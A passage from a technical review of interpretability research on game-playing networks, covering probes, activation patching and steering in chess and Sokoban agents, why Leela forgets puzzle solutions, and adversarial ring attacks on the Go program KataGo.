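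A powerful probe may learn a concept itself rather than find it in the network, but a linear probe can miss information that is present. Pálsson and Björnsson showed this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and restored it almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly everything about the position. As the autoencoder improved, a linear probe on those 32 numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen, while a neural-network probe followed the true trend more closely. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, especially if the network is small and has to compress a lot.

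### Concepts that occur together

None of the controls for the probe's own learning rules out a confound, in which the network represents a different concept that usually occurs with the one being tested. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method.

Suppose that in a set of 100 chess positions, half have a safe king and half do not. Both queens are gone in 40 of the safe positions but only 10 of the unsafe ones. A probe that detects only the absence of queens will be right about king safety in 80 of the 100 positions. It will also outperform a probe on an untrained network if training made queens easier to detect. Testing the probe only on positions with the queens still on the board exposes the confound, because it will call every king unsafe, including the safe ones.

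A change of setting can break up such combinations on a larger scale. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so familiar openings disappear but ideas such as control of the centre still apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a large chess network using 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts, 40 for each of six concepts. The network plays at grandmaster level without search, and it learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than self-play.

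Probes fitted to ordinary chess positions became less accurate on Chess960 for all six concepts and all three types of probe. The abstract gives the drop as 10 to 20%, but the detailed results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. Accuracy fell most for knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares for a knight, and least for control of the centre.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts. The drop could equally come from the probes. A probe fitted to ordinary positions may have learned to read features that accompany an outpost in familiar openings, even if the network also represents outposts in a more general way. Fitting probes to Chess960 positions should help separate these explanations, but such probes were more accurate in half of the comparisons and less accurate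 in the other half, and they were fitted to only 240 positions. The network also plays much worse in Chess960, which suggests that some of the problem lies in the network.

The same study found that probe accuracy fell with depth, from as much as 85% in the early layers to between 50 and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien. Concepts also fade in AlphaZero, which suggests a less dramatic explanation. A network that is about to output a move may no longer use a separate record of who controls the centre. The concepts may also survive in a form that these probes could not detect. The study's neural-network probe could have helped find them, but it was less accurate than the linear probes even in ordinary chess, probably because it had too few examples.

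### Concepts chosen in advance

A probe can find only concepts that someone has defined, and the result depends on the exact definition. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), an earlier paper by Pálsson and Björnsson, compared Stockfish's neural network with the hand-written formula it replaced. A weighted sum of the formula's 13 components accounted for less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. King safety was among the worst matches; probes detected it poorly, and it contributed less than a quarter as much to predicting the network's evaluations as to predicting the formula's.

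The network seems to assess king safety by a better method than the formula that the probe tested for. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side was clearly better, and found that the formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could immediately attack the king. The network's assessments of these attacks were more realistic. A failed probe for "king safety" therefore refutes only the claim that the network represents king safety as that programmer defined it.

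A successful probe can also be misleading. Stockfish's king safety score might be readable from the activations because the network computes something broader that agrees with it in most positions. An explanation that uses the human term will then be wrong in the remaining positions, which may be the ones where the system's play surprises people. Schut and colleagues avoid relying on a fixed list of human concepts by searching AlphaZero's activations for concepts that people have not yet named.

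McGrath and colleagues claim only that probing can establish whether a strong network's activations resemble human concepts enough to make deeper study worthwhile. Without any resemblance, people would struggle to understand even a faithful explanation of the network's decisions. Their evidence of sufficient resemblance is convincing, because the resemblance appeared without training on human games and survived all three controls. But even a probe that passes the same controls may find something with little influence on the choice of move. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026), a linear probe detected pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it, far better than probes on the raw board, an untrained network or random labels. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction associated with pins, the network's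 forecast changed, but its recommended move rarely did.

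## Testing whether the network uses what it represents

Interventions like the one on pins can support an explanation or count against it, depending on whether the network's choice changes as the explanation predicts. Researchers mostly intervene by patching, ablation or steering.

### Patching, ablation and steering

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. The experimenter makes a small change to a position so that a different move becomes best, runs the network on the altered position, and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the network on the original position, overwrites the activations at one chosen place, such as a single square in a single layer, with the saved ones, and lets the remaining layers run. If the original best move loses most of its probability, the output depends on something at that place that differs between the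 two positions. Repeating this at each place maps where the relevant information is at each layer.

The choice of altered position determines what the test can detect. If the altered position has little in common with the original, patching almost anywhere will change the output. The experimenter can also copy in the other direction, from the original run into the altered one, to test whether patching one place is enough to restore the original move.

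*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, often by setting its output to zero, and needs no second position. But zeroing an output can give misleading results, as Geng and colleagues found with circuits. A weak effect is also hard to interpret, because other components may do the same job.

*Steering* is meant to strengthen the network's representation of a concept by adding a direction, often the weights of a probe, to the activations. The experimenter has to choose how much to add, because too little has no effect and too much can make the behaviour erratic whatever the direction represents.

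A common measure of the effect is the change in a move's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose patching lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Its log-odds fall from log(0.5/0.5) = 0 to log(0.13/0.87) ≈ −1.90, a reduction of about 1.90. The same reduction would take a move from 90% to 57%, or from 10% to 1.6%. Log-odds make effects comparable across positions because lowering a move's raw score by 1.90, while the other scores stay fixed, reduces its log-odds by 1.90 whatever its starting probability.

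All these methods can push a network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across a wide range of methods, including some that use only natural values. For example, if two activations always rise and fall together and an experimenter patches only one, each value is normal but the combination is not. This may be harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. It is misleading if the unusual state activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use, because the output may then change as the experimenter predicted, but for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers have no ground truth for telling these cases apart in a real network. A successful intervention is therefore more convincing if random changes of the same size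 don't have the same effect, and if a method with different weaknesses gives the same answer.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a chess network looks ahead even without a tree search. They used the network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. The network had learned to match the results of searches by an earlier version. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called *attention heads* carry information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information passes from one to the other.

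In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, something in the network should represent that rook move, and interfering with this representation should make the knight move less likely.

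A network could solve many puzzles by recognizing a familiar pattern, which makes them poor tests. The researchers therefore used a tiny version of Leela to filter 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess. They discarded any puzzle where the tiny network gave more than 10% probability to one of the solver's moves. They also kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, and where the tiny network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the continuation was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

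The tiny network also helped produce the altered boards. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn. It kept a change only if Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10% while the tiny network's log-odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. It then discarded changes that made the player's position much better and picked the remaining one that affected the tiny network's choices least. The altered boards therefore spoil the winning move for reasons that a weak player would miss, and patching should locate whatever makes Leela sensitive to those reasons.

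In the early layers, patching had the largest effect on the square that differed between the two boards. In the last layers, the most important square was the target of the first move (g6 in the example), because the policy computes a move's score from the squares where it starts and ends. In the layers between, the target of the third move became important. Jenner and colleagues found that patching this square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

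Their second line of evidence came from the attention heads. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting the single weight for that connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of the move's target square. If the piece was a rook, for example, the network could no longer use those heads to work out what the rook would attack from there. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square instead,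 had little effect.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's target square from the activations and the first move's target. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The evidence is strong that Leela's first move in these puzzles often depends on information about the third. General damage to the network is an unlikely explanation, given that the patched activations came from nearly identical positions and given the tests with other pieces and random squares. However, the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play, because the researchers chose hard puzzles that Leela solved. The opponent's reply landed on the first move's target square in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% in the original collection, and most effects were much weaker when it landed elsewhere. In those puzzles,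 zeroing the single weight in L12H12 even had less effect than zeroing all the others. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) later repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong.

### Further ahead, and more than one line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended on which moves shared a square. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece that had made the third, and weak when the fourth move landed on the fifth move's target square. A probe could detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy. Head L12H12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and head L12H17 mattered more in the rest.

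Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles with a single best line. To find out whether Leela compares alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles where it gave about half its probability to each of two first moves. Patching the square for the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. So its choice can depend on what follows both moves, which matters when explaining why it chose one move rather than the other.

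Probes could decode the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the squares involved in those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares in the player's moves. The network may not use this information, or it may use it in a form spread over several squares, which patching one square at a time would miss.

Cruz says that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Leela might have learned the knight sacrifice and the rook's checkmate as a single pattern, and patching h4 could still have a large effect. The tests therefore support "Leela's knight move depends on the rook move that follows" better than "Leela calculated that the rook would give checkmate". Even the first statement needs a test on the particular puzzle, because the published effects are averages.

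### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan is a route for the player and the boxes, which researchers can compare with what the agent does next. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in search or model of the game. Its network has three layers, which run three times before each action and carry their activations over to the next step. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of an 8×8 board.

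The researchers began with linear probes for two concepts. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". Each probe received only one square's activations but did far better than a probe given the board itself.

The researchers then drew the probes' predictions for all the squares as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network ran, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes a longer route replaced a blocked one. When they held the agent still for five steps, the arrows came to match its later behaviour more closely. These observations suggest that the agent forms and revises plans, but they do not show that it follows them.

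In the final step, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and they added its direction for the appropriate movement to the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random directions of similar size as the control.

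| Layer | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions clearly did better than the random ones, but the random results show why a control is necessary. Their success rates varied so much that, for the agent's route in layers 2 and 3, at least one of the five random sets must have succeeded more than 60% of the time. Apparently, disturbing the short route was sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. A single successful steering experiment would therefore have been weak evidence that the direction represented what the researchers thought it did.

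### A harder causal test

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested an agent of the same design on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. They also steered more precisely. Bush and colleagues added the whole probe vector p to the activations h, however strongly the activations already pointed that way. Taufeeque and colleagues added only as much as they needed to raise the probe's reading, h · p, to a chosen level α:

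h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Suppose h is (1, 1), p is (3, 4) and α is 10. The reading is then 7. The formula gives (1.36, 1.48), whose reading is exactly 10. Adding p itself would give (4, 5), whose reading is 32. The researchers also set the readings for the competing directions to zero. They report that the simpler method was not enough to produce causal effects on these levels, and that a high α could still make the agent act at random.

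The next table compares how well each probe predicted the agent's behaviour with how often steering changed its action as intended. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a probe finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. The average effect is calculated from 24,000 data points. The best-case figure counts a success if any of the alternatives worked, and for boxes it excludes pushes that would obviously trap a box.

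| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but steering with it rarely worked. The box directions passed both tests, so Taufeeque and colleagues treat them as the agent's plan. The plan's influence is limited, though, since the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it once they stopped steering towards a poor one.

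Interventions also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that circling gives the network more time to improve its plan before a push it cannot undo. When they held the agent still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Both results support their explanation.

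### How the network builds a plan

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that they could read the plan without a probe (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). The network's activations form 96 channels, each with one number per square. In some of these channels, called *path channels*, a high number means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction, such as right. Other path channels do the same for the agent or combine several directions.

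To test these labels, the researchers erased each path channel's memory of the previous step and let the network recompute the channel from the current board. This keeps the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero would. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they erased the memory of all 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they erased that of the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%.

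The network's weights show how the plan develops. Some weights start short segments of a route beside boxes and targets, and others extend each segment one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked segment and erase it. If two routes for a box compete, the direction with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this competition in one level, both routes stayed active. They found the same main mechanisms in four other trained networks.

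The agent tends to take the shorter of two routes because that route's segments usually connect the box to the target sooner. The path channels do not record a route's length, though an observer might say that the agent compares lengths because each step reduces the reward by 0.1. That penalty may well be why training favoured short routes. The researchers used the effect of connecting sooner to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

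The earlier steering failures were partly due to the probe, which had put weight on channels that merely correlated with the agent's movement. Changing the agent's direction through its path channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The channels for the agent's movement also matter only when it isn't pushing a box, which probably helps explain why Bush and colleagues had so much success with the agent's route, since their levels required it to walk some distance before reaching any boxes.

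Both teams decoded a plan from the network and changed the agent's behaviour by altering it. Bush and colleagues redirected whole routes in levels designed for the purpose, while Taufeeque and colleagues showed that the effect occurs in hard levels and traced how the plan forms. They differ on whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues describe the process as a search that evaluates plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which a search generates several plans, predicts how well each will turn out and picks the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this, partly because they could not find a value for each plan in the activations. Their 2025 account describes something closer to a search, with competing routes and a way to choose between them, but the strength of a route's activation is only a rough substitute for a forecast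 of its result.

### Replacing Leela's layers with sparse features

Chess networks are larger, and researchers have not found channels with such simple meanings in them. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained substitutes for the components in each layer of a newer Leela network. For each square, a substitute imitates its component's output by adding up 30 *features*, which are patterns selected from a learned set of 16,384. Using so few features makes it easier to inspect them one by one.

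The researchers labelled a feature by looking at the squares where it was most active, then wrote a rule to check the label. *Precision* is how often the rule holds on squares where the feature is active. *Recall* is how often the feature is active on squares where the rule holds. If a feature is active on 200 squares and the rule holds on 190 of them, precision is 95%. If the rule holds on 950 squares in total, recall is 20%.

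| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight is on this square | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture a piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| An enemy rook covers this square along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The enemy queen threatens to give checkmate here | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to labels that are broader than the features. For example, the feature labeled as detecting queen threats may respond only to a particular kind of threat. If so, the label is incomplete, and an inactive feature is weak evidence that the network has not detected a threat on that square. The published table covers 21 features out of nearly half a million, so it shows that some features have clear meanings but not that most do.

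The main case study is a position where White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela gives this move a probability of 28.8%, but gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7. Leela rarely makes this kind of mistake. It solved 99.6% of 20,000 puzzles with a checkmate in one move. The researchers looked for features that affected the queen move's probability and intervened on several of them. The last column of the table is calculated from the probabilities they report.

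| Intervention | Probability of the queen move | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | |
| Block three features from carrying information about the bishop on d3 to h7 | 23.4% | −0.28 |
| Subtract twice the contribution of those features | 0.7% | −4.05 |
| Copy the feature for enemy rook cover from g7 to h7 | 9.3% | −1.37 |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% | +3.31 |
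| Ablate the feature that detects the pawn on g2 | 90.6% | +3.17 |

The bishop supports the queen on h7, so it makes sense that blocking information about the bishop weakens the move. The much larger effect in the next row is harder to interpret because it comes from subtracting the feature's contribution twice. Subtracting it once would remove it, but subtracting it twice reverses its sign, which may produce a state that never normally occurs in the network. Copying the rook feature onto h7 also had the predicted effect, as if the rook guarded that square. Without this intervention, the feature's original absence from h7 would have been weak evidence, because the feature is active on fewer than a quarter of the squares that fit its label.

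The results for the pawn are the most convincing, because removing it from the board and ablating one feature inside the network had almost the same effect. They show that this pawn somehow keeps Leela from preferring the checkmate. Lin and colleagues propose that the pawn makes the network overvalue defence. They suggest that ablating the pawn feature makes the queen appear unprotected, which favours moving it. But when they suppressed the feature for queen exchanges, which seems to register this protection, the queen move gained only 3.62%, compared with 62 percentage points from ablating the pawn feature. This mechanism may be real, but it accounts for little of the effect.

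The substitutes also reproduce the network only partly. For every component, the average size of the error was less than 30% of the average size of the output, and the substitute accounted for more than 60% of the variation. The substitutes for the worst components could therefore still have substantial gaps. These figures also measure each component separately, so they do not show whether a network with all its layers replaced would choose the same moves. The steering experiments partly avoid this problem because the researchers altered activations in the original network, so any effect they found is an effect on Leela itself. Their account may still omit important causes that the features failed to capture.

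### The same move at different skill levels

Which components seem to matter can also depend on the test conditions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines Maia-3, a network that learned to imitate human players and so is not self-taught. It takes a chess rating as an input, so a researcher can make it play like a beginner or an expert without changing its parameters. Litman ablated each of the network's 128 attention heads at ratings from 700 to 2500 and recorded how much the raw score of a move changed. The average layer of the heads, weighted by these changes, shows how deep the important heads are.

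For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose. It also moved deeper for quiet moves and for blunders. Blunders became less likely as the rating rose, so greater confidence in a move can't be the whole explanation. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount to the knight moves at every rating, while the contribution of two deeper heads grew to 30% of the total effect. The position and the parameters stayed the same, but an explanation that named only the early head would miss much of what supports the same move at a rating of 2500.

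## When a correct account of the mechanism does not predict the move

Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's first move in a hard puzzle often depends on a later one, but they tested only puzzles that Leela solved, so their results leave open whether look-ahead determines the move or is one influence among several. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong even though the right move ranked first in one of its earlier layers.

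### Reading a move from every layer

Each of Leela's layers adds to the activations it receives from the previous one, so activations from the middle of the network have roughly the same format as those at the end. A component called the policy head turns the final activations into a probability for each move. The *logit lens* sends a middle layer's activations to the policy head as if they were final, which gives the move probabilities the network would output if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

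Leela also rescales its activations after every addition, so the researchers could not simply skip the later layers. Instead, they set those layers' contributions to zero and kept the rescaling. This makes the logit lens a form of ablation. The policy head never receives such activations in normal operation, so its output could have been meaningless. To check, Sandmann and colleagues had the policies from different layers play one another. The early policies played chess, but weakly. The policy read from the input had an Elo rating of 351, and the rating rose to 993 after layer 5, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

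Other versions of the method train a small decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. Such a decoder would be a poor choice here, because the researchers were looking for disagreement between the middle layers and the output, and the decoder's training penalizes it.

### A checkmate that disappears

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They started from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under these filters.

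In one of them, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen.

| Policy read after | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The final policy prefers a retreat to c8, which Stockfish evaluates as almost five pawns worse than equality for Black.

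After layer 0, the four captures available to the queen share 98% of the probability, so at that point the network probably just favours captures. The high figures in the early layers are therefore not evidence of look-ahead by themselves. The researchers had to intervene to establish that look-ahead contributed.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests that Jenner and colleagues used. Patching the target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so part of this gap may come from the positions themselves.

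The remaining test cuts a single connection in head L12H12, the one from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the example, this lowers the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. The log-odds before and after are

log(0.058/0.942) ≈ −2.79 and log(0.010/0.990) ≈ −4.60

a fall of 1.81. The paper gives 1.79, presumably from unrounded probabilities. The connection therefore matters a good deal, even though Leela would not have chosen the capture either way.

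The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test. It is harder to show that the earlier layers needed look-ahead to find the right move. Among 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first after layer 13, cutting the one connection removed the move from first place in 29.9%, compared with 9.8% when the researchers cut all the head's other connections instead. Cutting both the one connection and the corresponding connection in a second head removed the move from first place in 44.4%. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds because the information can travel by other routes.

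Information about the winning line reaches Leela's policy in these puzzles, but the network as a whole does not forecast a win from the puzzle position. In the example, its value output gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the queen capture and 99.8% after it. Across the forgotten puzzles, the average chance is 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. The paper's description of Leela as solving these puzzles internally and then giving the wrong answer therefore seems too strong, and it would be misleading to say that Leela found the checkmate and rejected it.

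### What competes with look-ahead

In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and about three-quarters of the correct first moves give check. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela ranks a quiet move highest. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers generally favor safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these.

To measure such preferences, they used Stockfish 8's hand-written scores for concepts such as king safety. For a concept c and a layer's policy π, the preference is

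Δc = Σ π(m) · (c after move m − c before it)

summed over the legal moves. Suppose one move lowers the player's king safety by 40 hundredths of a pawn and another raises it by 20. A layer that gives these moves 70% and 30% has a preference of −22. A later layer that gives them 20% and 80% has a preference of +8. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the opposing king, while the late layers increasingly favoured the player's own king safety and moves that reduce the opponent's threats.

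The researchers then steered the network against this late preference. They found the direction in the layer 13 activations that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and subtracted it on every square. They chose the strength on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that Leela had missed, but failed 129 that Leela had solved. At the same strength, steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose that strength. Random directions helped much less, so the improvement does not come from just any disturbance to the activations.

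This is good evidence that caution can suppress the right move, but weaker evidence that it did so in every recovered puzzle. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the separate set of puzzles in which no layer had preferred the solution. Steering apparently had no earlier success to restore in those puzzles, so part of its effect must be a broader push towards aggressive moves, which puzzles tend to reward. Sandmann and colleagues considered a related objection, that their safety concepts merely identify captures and checks. Concepts that distinguish captures and checks well from other moves did tend to steer better, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than this tendency predicts.

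They state several other limits. They do not know how the network implements the preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one network. The method also uses Stockfish's concepts as proxies for whatever the network represents, and it looks only one move ahead when it scores them.

### The training objective is not to blame

Another possible explanation is that training taught Leela to avoid these moves. Leela's policy learns to match how often a search visits each move, so if the search had overlooked the sacrifices, the policy would have learned to overlook them too. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the self-play search with its original settings on each forgotten puzzle. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come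 up in training, they would have moved the policy towards the solution.

By the same objective, the policy read after layer 13 was better than the final one in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles but only 7.3% of the solved ones. The last layer therefore usually improves the policy, which may be why training produced it. The researchers conclude that the network learned a preference that suits the positions it trained on and also applies it to positions where that preference fails.

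The search also corrects most of these errors in actual play. With a budget of one position per move, the engine plays the policy's top choice and misses every forgotten puzzle. It finds the right first move in 53.7% of them with 8 positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. So an explanation of the policy's mistake would usually be wrong about the full engine, because the full engine does not make it.

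### Explaining the move Leela prefers

Suppose someone asks why Leela's policy rates the queen's retreat to c8 above the winning capture on f1. The answer "it looks ahead" is true in this position, as the cut connection shows, but look-ahead favours the capture, so the answer doesn't explain the retreat. Someone who knew only that Leela looks ahead would also expect it to find a checkmate in two.

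A better explanation includes both effects on the probability of the capture. Look-ahead raised it, and the last two layers lowered it from 88.3% to 5.8%, probably because they favour safer moves. That fall is about 4.8 in log-odds, compared with about 1.8 from cutting the look-ahead connection. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different interventions, but it shows why an explanation can identify a real mechanism with a substantial effect and still predict the wrong move.

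The explanation has the same gap for moves that Leela gets right. On solved puzzles, the median probability of the correct move rises from 46.9% after layer 13 to 79.5% in the final output, so the last layer contributes a good deal to these moves too. The conflict could not have appeared in Jenner and colleagues' data, because in every puzzle they kept, the other influences either agreed with look-ahead or were too weak to overrule it. Anyone who explains a move by a mechanism should therefore also test positions where the mechanism favours one move and the system chooses another.

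### A ring of stones in Go

An explanation can also go wrong by describing the mechanism too generally. Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. Since much of the game depends on which groups are alive, a natural explanation of a strong program's forecasts would be that it judges which groups live.

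The Go program KataGo learned by self-play, with a method similar to AlphaZero's, and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not read its parameters, and it used the network in its search to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. When the researchers blocked this trick, a new attacker found a different weakness.

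This attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker plays Go badly by ordinary standards and loses to amateurs.

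In the games it loses, KataGo typically forecasts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. The attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### What KataGo may be computing instead

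KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the discussion under the online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Wu suggested that the network passes counts of liberties along connected stones. If the stones form a ring, a count could travel around it and include the same liberties more than once, so the network would overestimate the group's safety. Wu estimated that a simple method like this would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to favor a more complicated one. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

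KataGo's errors fit this explanation. Wu points out that KataGo handles other life-and-death problems with liberties inside the group, and fails specifically when a large ring is present. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on a ring with those on a nearly identical position where one changed stone broke the ring. The differences were small in layer 25 and strong in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack changed those channels in a similar way. These comparisons indicate where to look, but do not show that the channels count liberties.

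Wu's explanation was partly that KataGo, like AlphaZero, uses a convolutional network, whose small filters may favour methods that work from stone to stone. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a Go program with a transformer, whose layers can connect distant points directly. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against it, again by capturing rings. The weakness therefore does not require convolution. The shortage of rings in training could still explain it, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents of its own strength may never have to learn about such positions.

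### Defences that hold until the next attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share (at first 0.08%) of its self-play games from positions with rings. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network running only 32 simulations per move. Someone who tested only against that attacker could reasonably have concluded that KataGo now judged rings correctly.

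Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later KataGo networks and tried two other defences, the transformer and nine rounds of alternately training the attacker and the defender.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
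| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
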